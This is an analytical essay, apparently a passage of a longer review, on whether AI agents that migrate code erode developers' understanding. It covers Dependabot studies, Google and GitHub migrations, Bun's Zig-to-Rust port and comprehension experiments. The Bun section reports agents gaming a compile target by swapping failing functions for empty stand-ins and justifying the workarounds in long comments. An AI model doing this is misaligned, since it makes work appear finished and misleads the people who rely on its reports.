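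Interviewees in the three communities ranged from one who never updated dependencies to a few who followed every change. Only four actively monitored the libraries they used. Seven took part in those libraries' development, including an Eclipse developer who found it easier to "just learn all the projects" than to persuade others to make changes for him. People like him must have learned a lot, though much of it was about other people's code. The interviews show the range of habits but don't show how common each one is, and Bogart and colleagues warn against reading much into the counts.

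Some developers already had their migrations done for them. One Eclipse maintainer wanted to retire an old interface, so he wrote patches for all the packages in the Eclipse core that still used it. An npm developer whose users mostly worked in the same building helped them change their code. The owners of those packages were in much the same position as someone who receives a pull request from an agent, because someone else had done the work on their code and learned whatever there was to learn from it. Unlike with an agent, they could go back to that person later with a question.

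### Dependabot and Renovate

From 2017, software took over much of the routine work. A team using Dependabot adds a settings file that specifies which dependencies to watch, whether to check them daily, weekly or monthly, and how many pull requests can be open at once (five by default). Dependabot includes the release notes in its pull requests if it can find them, but it doesn't rewrite the program to suit the new version. If the library has renamed a function that the program calls, the checks fail and a developer has to fix the program.

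Renovate, which appeared the same year, is similar but has more settings. By early 2023 it could combine several updates in one pull request and merge them without a person's approval, while Dependabot could do neither at the time.

*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,823 GitHub projects that used Dependabot and surveyed 131 developers. The projects merged 70% of 502,752 ordinary version updates, and half of those merges happened within about four hours. The rate for all projects is probably lower, since the sample included only those that had merged at least ten of Dependabot's pull requests. An earlier study of a similar tool, Greenkeeper, found that developers merged only 32%.

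Dependabot probably helped projects keep up. In 613 JavaScript projects, dependencies were on average 74 days behind their latest versions three months before the project adopted Dependabot, 49 days behind at adoption, and 25 days behind three months later. Many of these teams were therefore already catching up, but the average also dropped sharply when they adopted it.

How developers decided to merge updates matters for the first premise. Dependabot can display a compatibility score, the percentage of automatic checks that passed when other projects made the same update. He et al. found a score on only 3.4% of the pull requests, and developers relied on their own tests instead. About 85% said they responded quickly to updates they could merge safely. One wrote, "I almost never have to look at Dependabot PRs because I have tests." Nearly all the updates in that developer's projects merged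 automatically. Across the sample, add-on tools automatically merged about 8% of the pull requests.

Other developers used Dependabot only for notifications and did the updates themselves. They could do this without reading any code. One waited until something needed updating and then used the package manager to update everything at once.

One survey respondent wrote that with "good tests and an understanding of the code base", it is trivial to tell whether an update is safe. This answer suggests that developers can already have that understanding before an update, rather than gain it from the update.

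Developers complained mainly about the number of pull requests. The median project had received 204. Developers in 336 projects told Dependabot to check less often, and 206 projects, or 11.3%, removed it. Only 27 of the 206 gave a reason, and nine of those blamed the stream of notifications. More than two thirds of the 206 switched to other automation, usually Renovate. Asked in the survey what they wanted from such a tool, 29 people said grouped updates and 19 said automatic merging.

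GitHub had refused to add automatic merging because a malicious release could then spread without a maintainer's supervision. Some of the developers who wanted the feature knew about this risk, and one said he was basically merging without a check already. So developers were doing little review of routine updates well before agents could write the code, and many wanted to do even less.

### What an agent replaces

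When an agent updates a library the team would have left alone, developers lose no chance to learn. They lose almost none when it handles a version bump that passes its tests, which some developers were already merging unread. Replacing a renamed function takes a little more work but teaches hardly anything more. By the rough count above, only about 14 in 100 library updates cause a compilation error or a test failure from changed behaviour, and many of those can be fixed mechanically. The first premise therefore looks false for most library updates.

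Migration seems to teach more when an update makes somebody trace what the program does. A developer who follows the lost web request, or finds out why thirty seconds became thirty milliseconds, has to learn how parts of the program fit together. Such updates are rare, but one afternoon spent finding out that a retry can buy a second seat may be worth more than a hundred version bumps. It therefore matters which updates agents take over. A team keeps most of what migration had to teach if agents handle the routine updates and people still investigate the odd failures, but it loses the most valuable lessons if agents investigate the failures too.

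All of this is an inference from what the work requires. The studies counted versions, builds, failed tests and opinions, but none tested what developers knew about their programs before and after a migration. To test this directly, researchers could ask developers to explain part of a program, have some migrate it by hand while others spent the same number of days fixing bugs in it, and then ask everyone to explain it again. If the developers who fixed bugs learned just as much, the first premise would be false even for difficult migrations.

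The comparison with doing nothing is also not entirely reassuring, because a program that nobody migrates stays as its developers remember it. If an agent carries out an update they had put off for five years and changes calls in forty files, they haven't missed a lesson they would otherwise have had, but some of what they knew about the code is now out of date. A team's understanding could therefore shrink even if the first premise were false. Still, familiarity is a poor reason to keep an old version. Eleven of the sixteen developers who answered Kula and colleagues didn't know that the version they used had a security flaw.

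The studies also mostly cover smaller migrations, in which a project updates a library it already uses. They offer little evidence about moving to a new framework or porting a whole program to another language. Developers who do either by hand have to read far more of their own code, so the first premise is more plausible for these migrations. But so much work is also a strong reason not to start, and without an agent many of the ported programs might have stayed in the old language.

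## What agents migrate now, and the Bun port

The argument's second premise is that agents are taking over migration work. Agents now do a lot of it, including ports of whole programs, which are the migrations most likely to teach people something. But the premise is true only if people would otherwise have done the work, and some of the engineers involved say they wouldn't have.

### Migrations inside Google

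*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 migrations that three developers carried out over twelve months. An algorithm located the code to change, and a large language model helped change it. The developers submitted 595 code changes containing 93,574 edits, and the model generated 74.45% of the code changes. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier migrations by hand.

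Google's developers used to do this kind of migration manually, and AI took over part of that work. Another Google report, *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025), found that language models also made migrations easier to start, so some of them probably wouldn't have been done otherwise. According to heise online's *Google Ads rebuilds itself with AI*, Google's researchers warned that human checking could become a bottleneck because it requires specialists. They didn't yet know how the migrations would affect quality in the long run.

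*Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) lists several migrations for which Google uses AI. One replaces 32-bit identifiers with 64-bit ones, because signed 32-bit numbers stop at about 2.1 billion and Google would run out of identifiers. Each edit is tiny, but a developer working by hand has to trace the identifier through the program, as with the travel site's timeout.

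Rogers and Ranganathan also describe a harder migration of large YouTube models from TensorFlow to JAX. These machine learning frameworks organise a model's data so differently that simply translating the syntax won't work. One agent maps how the parts of the model depend on each other and plans the order of work. Another assigns the steps and handles failures, and a third writes, tests and repairs the code.

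To check a translated layer of the model, the system searches for the input that makes the outputs of the old and new versions differ most. It uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that increases the difference. If the largest difference it finds is negligible, the system treats the layers as equivalent. This is a much harder test than trying random inputs, although the search can still miss the worst case.

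The agents were 6.4 to 8 times faster than engineers migrating the models by hand. Human experts still review the results, and Google gives the agents written playbooks, some with examples from successful manual migrations. If engineers stop migrating models by hand, new examples for the playbooks will have to come from migrations that agents did.

### GitHub's move to Rust

In 2026, GitHub moved its Copilot runtime from TypeScript to Rust. The runtime is the program that manages an agent's sessions, tools and calls to a model. Toub, a Microsoft engineer who drove most of the port, reports in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that the result was 800,000 lines of production code. He thinks a rewrite of this size would have been unaffordable before agents.

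*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that moving the runtime to Rust took about 14.5 weeks and roughly $120,000 in model usage, with teammates reviewing the work. Nobody read all the new code, however. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the migration also took about three weeks of Toub's own time.

Toub's team replaced one component at a time while shipping 135 releases of the product. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, which would average about 6,250 lines each if they contained all the new code. That is far too much to read carefully in a short sitting, but a reviewer could consider one component while the rest of the program stayed familiar. GitHub also kept the command-line tool's interface in TypeScript (GitHub, 2026).

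It's hard to say what human learning this port replaced. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub's estimate that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two. A team that spent that long on a manual port would have come to know the runtime very well, but no team was going to do it because it would have taken so long. Toub's colleagues spent those months adding features to the runtime, which must have taught at least some of them about it.

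Asana and Airbnb have also used AI for test migrations they had long put off, according to Engineer's Codex. Agents have an advantage in migrations because the old program shows what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex adds that agents tend to miss the old program's hidden behaviour.

At Microsoft, agents also do much of the ordinary development around a migration. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026) describes a day in October when nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests, or about 135 each. Agents wrote most of the code, and the team moved the product's runtime from Python to Rust while customers were using it. Automated checks and AI reviewers examined every change. The engineers wrote specifications, set the architecture, and focused their own review on risky changes and on cases where the checks or reviewers disagreed.

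This is close to the division of labour in which people still handle the unusual failures, the most instructive part of migration. But the engineers see those failures only if a check or a reviewer flags a problem, and both could miss a fault like the travel site's timeout.

The second premise is therefore clearly true of some of Google's migrations but doubtful for GitHub's port, which agents made possible.

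### Breaking changes in agents' pull requests

Company accounts describe projects that went well enough to write about. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader sample. It compares how often pull requests by agents and by people in popular Python projects on GitHub introduced a potential breaking change into the project's own interface. The study measures how often agents create migration work for other people, not how well they carry out migrations.

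The unit of comparison was a patch, meaning the changes that one commit (a saved set of edits) made to one file. The researchers' tool reconstructed the code before and after each patch and looked for 17 patterns, such as a function that had disappeared or taken on different parameters. Agents had a potential breaking change in 805 of 23,333 patches, or 3.45%. People had one in 2,733 of 36,991, or 7.40%. The order reverses for maintenance:

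| Kind of work | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Chores are routine upkeep, and many dependency updates are labelled as chores. The reversal matters here because refactoring and chores resemble migration more than new features do. One possible explanation is that agents can add a feature without changing code that other programs rely on, but they have to know what uses old code to reorganise it safely.

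The tool can't confirm this explanation, because it detects only changes in the form of the code. It would miss a timeout that switched from seconds to milliseconds. It also can't distinguish accidental changes from deliberate ones. If maintainers ask an agent to remove an obsolete function, the tool counts the removal as a potential breaking change, and removing or renaming things is often the purpose of a refactoring. Some of the functions may have had no outside users. Ferdous and colleagues checked 94 of the flagged patches by hand and found that the tool had nearly always applied its patterns correctly, but their check didn't measure how many breaks the tool missed or whether the ones it found harmed anyone.

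Whole pull requests are harder to compare because the people's were much larger than the agents'. After the researchers filtered out tests and examples, a person's pull request averaged about 36 patches and an agent's averaged five. A potential breaking change appeared in 21.18% of the people's pull requests and 11.3% of the agents'.

Many of the agents' changes were also never merged. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) used the same collection and found that maintainers had merged 76.1% of the agents' Python pull requests. Across four languages, only 1.3% of the agents' pull requests added a new dependency. Each dependency is a likely source of later migrations, so these agents were creating little future work of that kind.

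All these pull requests came from agents available in 2025, before the model that ported Bun existed, so the rates may be quite different now. The contrast between adding code and maintaining it may have lasted longer than the rates, but the study can't show whether either has changed.

### How Bun moved from Zig to Rust

Bun is a toolkit for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner started it in 2021 by porting part of another tool, esbuild, from Go to Zig, line by line and without AI. He then wrote the rest of the first version within a year. Few people are likely to have known both the program and the work of porting as well as he did.

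The fullest account of the port is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner has an interest in the port's success. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite.

Sumner wanted to stop a steady stream of memory bugs. In Zig, programmers decide when to release memory that the program no longer needs. If they release it too early, the program may crash or read the wrong data, and if they forget, it uses more and more memory. Rust releases memory automatically in most cases, and its compiler rejects a lot of code that would use memory after its release.

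Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code thoroughly would have needed about a year to port it by hand, with no time for bug fixes or new features. He says they would never have done it and would have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time.

The agents didn't take this migration over from anyone, since nobody would have done it by hand. But a migration like this can still replace work that kept people familiar with the code. To fix a memory bug, a developer has to find out which parts of the program still use a piece of data, and often learns a rule that holds across many files. The port removed many of these bugs, which few people would want to keep, but it also removed the chance to learn from fixing them.

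Sumner chose a faithful port so that his team could still maintain the program. Before the agents wrote any code, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide of about 600 lines. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reproduces some of its rules. Agents had to keep Bun's callbacks instead of adopting Rust's usual approach to asynchronous tasks. They also had to leave a note for anyone comparing the two versions wherever Rust required them to rearrange code.

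A second document recorded how long each piece of data in Bun's structures had to stay in memory. Agents worked this out by tracing the Zig code. Other agents checked the two documents against each other, and Sumner read over the result. This process may have added to the team's understanding, because it produced a written record of rules that the Zig code had only implied.

After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. About 64 worked at once, 16 in each of four copies of the code. For each change, one agent wrote the Rust, two others reviewed it and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they caught a bug in code that had compiled without errors. The code called another library to close a connection, then released the connection's memory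 before the library had finished using it.

At first, agents sharing a copy of the code ran commands that interfered with one another's unsaved work. Later, when Sumner asked them to get the program to compile, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

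He dealt with most problems by changing the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself. This was efficient. A programmer who works this way for eleven days probably learns a great deal about how agents fail, but spends much less of that time on the details of the new program.

Once the agents had cleared about 16,000 compiler errors, they turned to the tests. Bun's test suite is in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both versions. On Debian Linux it has 60,624 tests, which make 1,386,826 assertions, or comparisons of actual with expected results. In the two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, eleven days after work began, when every test passed on all six supported platforms. The agents hadn't deleted or skipped any tests. At Anthropic's public prices, the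 model usage would have cost about $165,000.

### The call inside the assertion

The port introduced 19 known regressions, and Bun's team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but does different things. One of them involved Bun's development server, which updates a web page while a programmer edits it. Simplified, the two versions were:

```
// Zig
assert(graph.insertStale(file) == expected);

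// Rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

An assertion checks something the programmer believes to be true. This one checks that a file has the expected position in a list. But it also does some of the program's work, because `insertStale` puts the file in the list.

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates the expression in the brackets before calling it. That expression includes the call to `insert_stale`, which therefore adds the file in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` is a macro, which generates code during compilation. It generates the check in debug builds, which are for developers, but not in release builds, which are for users. Release builds therefore also omit the call to `insert_stale`, so the server never adds the file. As a result, live updates failed in some projects that used React, a library for building web pages. Developers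 who tried the same thing in a debug build saw no problem.

As with the travel site's timeout, the text stayed the same but its meaning changed. Someone who knew Bun's Zig code perfectly could have compared the two lines and approved the Rust one. To catch the mistake, a reader needed to know how Rust treats that macro and notice that the call inside it had a side effect.

Another regression was easier to see. Bun keeps long file names in a shared list, which it extends in blocks. The Zig code calculated the block size as 2,048. An agent set it to 64 in the Rust version and left a comment marking the value as temporary, but the value was still there when the port shipped for testing. The smaller blocks cut the list's capacity from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. A person reading the file would probably have questioned the temporary value.

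### Does anyone understand the new code?

Sumner argues that a developer who understands the Zig code also understands the Rust, because the agents translated it mechanically. He and his team find the two versions very similar to work with. He says he reviewed the port by checking that the AI reviewers were catching real differences between the versions and enforcing the two guides, and by reading a lot of the code himself with the Zig and Rust side by side.

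Liu objects in *My Thoughts on Bun's Rust Rewrite* that no human read the whole port. When Sumner merged it, two bots had approved the pull request, and the only human reviewer listed hadn't responded. According to Sumner's later account, he read part of the code, but he doesn't claim to have read all of it, which would have taken far longer than the port itself.

Liu's more interesting objection is that an agent can translate each function correctly and still break a constraint that connects many functions and exists only in the original author's head. Tests may miss the damage, which may go unnoticed until an unusual load causes a crash months later. The engineer on duty will then face a system that nobody has ever understood.

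This risk is serious when agents redesign a program, as they did with the shopping-mall system, but smaller in a faithful port. If every function does exactly what it did before and calls the same functions in the same order, the rules connecting them survive even if the translator doesn't know them. They break where the two languages differ, as in the assertion. Rust's compiler also enforces some rules about memory that Bun's developers previously had to remember. Most of the regressions Sumner describes come from specific differences between Zig and Rust. But these are the faults people have already found, and Liu is worried about faults that take a long time to appear.

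Sumner's claim depends on how well anyone understood the Zig code. He had written the first version, but Bun had grown since then. By his own account, about three months before the port, most of its pull requests already came from people prompting Claude. If nobody fully understood the Zig code, a faithful translation would leave the team with Rust code that nobody fully understands either.

The developer also has to know Rust. Danjou ported a command-line tool from Python to Rust in more than forty pull requests without being able to write Rust. Someone in that position still knows what the tool is for and what its commands should do, but depends on other people or agents to judge the code.

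In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who created Zig, attacks the port's reliance on tests. He describes the port as a million lines of "unreviewed" code and asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the test suite was good enough to catch everything. Kelley isn't neutral either. Bun used to give the Zig Software Foundation $60,000 a year, but the payments stopped after Anthropic bought Bun, and relations between the two projects had broken down.

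His question is still a good one. Bun's tests can show that the Rust version matches the Zig version in the cases they cover. They can't rule out new faults in rare sequences of events, where many of the old memory bugs occurred, and they missed the 19 regressions. "Unreviewed" is too strong, though, if AI review counts at all. This port can't settle whether tests and AI reviewers can replace people who know the code.

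Kelley thinks Bun's developers should have spent more time finding and fixing its bugs. That would probably have given them a better understanding of the Zig code. It would also have been slow, and users would have kept experiencing the crashes in the meantime.

### The delayed release

Merging the port did not release it to users. Sumner's team ran eleven rounds of AI security review and set up continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. The fuzzer passes any fault it finds to Claude, which proposes a fix for people to review. By July, this had led to about 15 pull requests.

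Claude Code started using the Rust version of Bun in June. Willison examined his installed copy and found an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust source files. According to Sumner, startup got 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the switch.

The public release took longer. Sumner announced Bun 1.4 for 7 July but missed that date. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* collects the later promises, including "tomorrow", and users' increasingly sarcastic replies. Bun 1.4 came out on 20 August, 100 days after the previous stable release.

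Piirainen, who had used Bun since 2022, took the delay as a sign that the rewrite was in trouble. That may have been true, but software often ships late, and this release contained much more than the port. The delay alone doesn't show that the developers no longer understood their code.

Bun's release notes (2026) list over 2,900 fixed issues, up to 35% less memory use and a fivefold drop in processor use when a small program is idle. Bun also passed 1,517 more tests from Node.js, the older JavaScript system whose behaviour it is meant to match.

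These figures include the effects of everything the team had done since version 1.3, so the port doesn't account for all of the improvement. Much of the saving in memory and processor time came from changes to how Bun allocates memory and schedules its clean-up, which the team might have made in Zig. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that the port left Bun too poorly understood to improve. They don't show whether people or agents had the understanding that the improvements required.

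### Agents prompting agents

By the time of the release, agents were also starting much of the work themselves. Piirainen quotes a post by Sumner saying that six months earlier, people had prompted Claude to write most of Bun's pull requests, but that most now came from "Claude prompting Claude". In the month before Piirainen wrote, robobun, the project's automated account, made 15,800 commits. Sumner made 790, though agents may have written some of those too. More than 5,000 pull requests were open.

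The thousands of commits that followed the port matter more for understanding than the eleven days of porting in May. A developer who knows the original program and Rust can understand a faithful port by learning the conventions in a 600-line guide. The amount to learn hardly grows with the size of the program, because the same few conventions apply throughout. The later commits have no such guide. Each may change the program in its own way, and even a developer who knew Bun well in May has to read the changes or ask about them to find out how.

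The problem is smaller than the number of commits suggests. Many bug fixes make a program behave as its developers already thought it did. Bun 1.3, for instance, leaked about three megabytes of memory every time a program used it to package code. Fixing the leak made Bun behave as expected for any developer who had assumed it released this memory. Changes that make Bun behave more like Node.js are also easier to follow without reading the code closely, since Node's own tests define the intended behavior.

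Bun 1.4 added tools for handling images, controlling web pages and scheduling tasks, and nobody could have learned how they work from earlier versions. The release notes also list two of the main networking modules as rewritten. If agents rewrote them after the port, knowing the old Zig code helps less with those modules. Sumner also plans to turn the translated code gradually into more natural Rust, which should be safer and easier for Rust programmers to read but will look less like the Zig his team knew.

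A later port shows the limit of the argument from resemblance. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced a tool that checks TypeScript programs for type errors. The tool, a port of Microsoft's typescript-go, passes all 51,210 checks in TypeScript's own conformance suite. Sumner's team considered that insufficient, so they also deliberately misconfigured 72 well-known projects and compared the two tools' error messages. But Bun's developers never understood Microsoft's code, so however closely the port follows it, they would have to study the original or the port to gain that understanding.

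Nobody has published a test of how well Bun's developers now understand Bun. One could ask them to explain and repair two parts of the code, one that has hardly changed since the port and one that agents have rewritten several times. If Sumner is right about faithful ports, they should handle the first about as well as they did when it was in Zig. Their results on the second would show how much continued delegation has weakened their understanding of the code.

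## What people understand of code they had an AI write

Researchers have tested how well people understand code they had an AI write, though on programs much smaller than Bun. The results bear on the argument's third premise, that directing and reviewing agents doesn't replace the understanding people gain by doing the work themselves. In most of these experiments, people produce some code with varying amounts of AI help, then answer questions about it or look for faults in it on their own.

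### Hunting for planted faults

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Julian Oertel, Jil Klünder and Regina Hebig gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks. Each task called for one method, a named block of code that does a single job. One removes the line break at the end of a text, another converts percentages into grades, and the third calculates invoices for different types of customer.

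Each participant wrote one method by hand, produced a second with a chat model, and only read the description of a third. They then searched all three for faults the researchers had planted, seeing the third method's code for the first time.

The study used a crossover design, in which everyone worked under all three conditions. A strong programmer therefore raised the results for each condition. If one group had written by hand and another had used the model, a few strong programmers in the first group could have created a difference on their own. The researchers also rotated the tasks, so that one person might write the grades method by hand and use the model for the invoices, while another did the opposite. They varied the order of the tasks as well.

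Participants thought the study was about code quality and efficiency. They might have studied the code unusually closely if they had expected a test of understanding. They read each description before learning whether they could use the model. They had to revise any code that failed a set of hidden tests, so both of their final methods passed those tests.

The researchers then planted four faults in each of the participant's two methods and five in the unseen one, such as a plus changed to a minus, a reversed condition or a number shifted by one. The code still compiled, so participants had to follow its logic to find them.

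| | Written by hand | Produced with the model | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Modelled time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Wrong markings | 3 of 127 | 4 of 116 | 17 of 134 |

The modelled times adjust for differences between people, tasks and the order of work. One sentence in the paper reverses the comparison between self-written and unseen code, but the averages show that participants took about 2.7 times as long per fault in unseen code as in their own.

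People understood code they had produced with the model less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than a stranger's code. Writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting them into the program evidently taught them something. They may also have understood this code better than a stranger's partly because they had already spent a quarter of an hour on the problem.

The gap between the first two columns is also small in absolute terms. Each column covers 140 planted faults, four for each of 35 people. Participants found 124 in the code they had written themselves and 112 in the code they had produced with the model. They spent 22% less time per fault on self-written code, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 1% to 38%.

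Memory explains some of the difference. Participants said they had found 59.3% of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% of those in the model's code. Oertel and colleagues accept that their test may partly measure recall. If so, the advantage of writing by hand should shrink over the following months as people forget the code. Other things they learned by writing the code may last longer. Five participants thought the mistakes they made while programming had shown them where to look for faults.

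Before the search, 18 of 33 participants rated their understanding of both methods equally, 12 rated the handwritten one higher and three the model's. Higher ratings went with faster searches, so people had some idea of how well they understood the code. They were worse at telling whether a person or a model had written a method. One participant said human code was usually easier to follow and gave as an example the unseen method, which a model had written.

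Ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially. One described the process as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

The tasks were tiny, and participants didn't use an agent. They typed questions into a chat window and copied what they wanted from the answers. The model was Qwen3-32B, a small one from 2025, which the researchers ran themselves with its reasoning mode off. Given only the description of the grades task, it failed on its first attempt in all ten trials. With a better model, people would have had less to correct and might have understood less as a result. But a better model might also have written code closer to what they expected, which would have been easier to follow.

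### How long the saving lasts

Programming took participants an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds by hand and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the model, a saving of 610 seconds. Searching the model's code later took 30 seconds longer. At that rate, the author of a method would have to go through it about 20 times before the extra reading cancelled the saving. Authors probably never go through most small methods that often.

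This calculation leaves out the faults people missed, which were 16 of 140 in their own code and 28 of 140 in the model's, or 8.6 more per hundred. If each reading involves one real fault, and a missed fault takes half an hour to deal with later, the extra misses add an average of about 154 seconds per reading (8.6% of 1,800). With the 30 seconds of slower reading, the total is 184 seconds, which uses up the time saved after three or four readings. If a missed fault takes a whole working day, the average time lost on a single reading is more than the time saved.

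Both assumptions are invented, but they show that the harm from a missed fault matters far more than reading speed. The model is well worth using for a method that formats a page heading, but saving ten minutes is a very small benefit when the code decides whether the travel site retries a booking.

Other omitted factors favour using the model. The 30-second penalty should shrink with each reading, because the person who used the model gets to know the code while the person who wrote it by hand forgets some of it. The penalty also applies only to the author, since a colleague who reads the method later hasn't seen either version before.

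The calculation can't simply be scaled up to a large system. A method fits on one screen, but in a program of 100,000 lines the reader first has to work out which part matters and which rules connect it to the rest. Recovering understanding might then take much more time, though an agent would also save far more time on the writing. Three participants who saw little or no difference between the methods expected a difference in larger tasks, but the experiment has no data on this.

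### A new library, a new game and two existing programs

Migrations often require developers to learn a new library. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether developers still learn one when an AI helps. According to Anthropic's published account, which presents the study as its own, 52 mostly junior software engineers built two features with Trio, a Python library for programs that do other work while they wait for something, such as a server's response. One group worked by hand, and the other had an AI assistant beside the editor that could see their code and write the whole solution on request.

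Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group had finished the coding task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people in that group had spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Participants knew a quiz was coming, which makes the gap more striking, although the researchers also encouraged them to work fast. Oertel and colleagues summarise earlier memory experiments in which people who handed off mental work remembered less afterwards, but the loss almost vanished if they expected a test.

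The engineers who worked by hand ran into more errors, including some from misunderstanding parts of Trio that the quiz also covered. Shen and Tamkin suspect that resolving these errors taught the engineers how to debug. This fits what the five participants in the fault hunt said about their own mistakes.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to the way people use agents. They had 54 computer science students build a browser game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half the students had an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered snippets of at most five lines. The experiment compares heavy delegation with light help, and no group worked without AI.

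The students then answered twelve questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets shown in each question. In one type of question, they had to pick which of two equivalent snippets came from their program. Chatbot users got 96% right and agent users 59%, not much better than guessing. On questions about what a piece of code was for, chatbot users scored 86% and agent users 63%.

The gap disappeared on a fourth type of question, which asked students to predict what would happen to the website if a given snippet changed. Agent users scored 74% and chatbot users 75%. These questions come closest to testing what a developer needs to know to change a program safely. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the site behaved without understanding the code. Both groups got about a quarter of them wrong, so they weren't trivial.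 But with 27 students in each group, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

Next, all the students extended their games with help only from the chatbot. They added another way to win, coloured the symbols and built a reset button. The two groups did about equally well. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that agent users gained about 18 percentage points from starting with more complete code and lost about 20 from understanding it less. This split is less certain than the overall result because the researchers assigned the tools at random but could not do the same for levels of understanding.

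The other two experiments used existing programs. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students an unfamiliar sports web application of 3,818 lines. The students added one feature without Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, and then a similar one with it. Copilot roughly halved the time they took on the first part of the task and raised the average number of tests passed from 4.2 to 7.2 out of 13. They scored 52% on questions about the program without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

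Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they already knew something about the program when they began the second half. This should have raised their later scores, although tiredness may have lowered them. One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored 5 out of 15 for comprehension.

In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave 21 students a task presented as a migration. The students had to move an online shop's user account management from an outside service to the shop's own server. Their first task was to get registration working, and 11 of them had ChatGPT while 10 did not. They then all worked on login without AI or the web. The shop's browser code had 234 files, and each task required changes to at least five files across the system.

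After each task, students sketched how the parts of the system fitted together and answered questions about the code. Those with ChatGPT averaged 0.59 out of 1, and those without it averaged 0.62. Six of the 11 students with ChatGPT finished the first task, as did four of the 10 without it. Only one student with ChatGPT and two without it finished the second.

### Where the experiments disagree

The scores come from different tests, so only the gaps within each row are comparable. The figures for Balepur and colleagues are averages over the four question types.

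| Study | What the test covered | Less AI | More AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | Faults in a method the person had just produced | 88.5% | 80% |
| Shen and Tamkin | A library the person had just used | 67% | 50% |
| Balepur and colleagues | A website the person had just built | about 84% | about 67% |
| Qiao and colleagues | An existing program | 52% | 48% |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | An existing program | 62% | 59% |

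People who used more AI scored lower in every row, but the gap is clear only for new code and new libraries. Migration usually involves an existing program, and the gaps for existing programs are small enough that they could be due to chance.

One reason may be the size of the studies. Scores in the study by Alakmeh and colleagues varied so widely that the true difference could be anywhere from 26 points in favour of working without ChatGPT to 20 points in favour of working with it. A gap as large as Shen and Tamkin's falls well within that range, so the results don't show that AI assistance is harmless for work on existing programs.

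The amount of code may also matter. A new feature in Qiao and colleagues' application took about 80 lines, or 2% of the program, and the questions were mostly about the other 98%. Neither the students nor Copilot had written that code, and half an hour was too short to explore it properly in either condition. An agent that ports a whole program rewrites nearly every line, which is closer to the cases in the first three rows of the table.

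The experiments also tested different kinds of knowledge. The largest gap was in recognising one's own code, but a developer can make up for that by opening the file. The ability to find errors is harder to replace, and people who had used AI were worse at it in both Shen and Tamkin's quiz and the fault hunt.

### Habits that went with better understanding

Shen and Tamkin sorted the people in their AI group into six patterns of use. In three of these patterns, people relied on the AI to write or fix the code, and their average scores were between 24% and 39%. The four people who kept asking the AI to fix their errors had the lowest scores and took the longest.

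Seven others asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65%, nearly as much as the group without AI, and were faster on average than people who used AI in any other way except complete delegation. Two people let the assistant write the code and then questioned it about the result. They averaged 86%, but two people are too few to support a recommendation.

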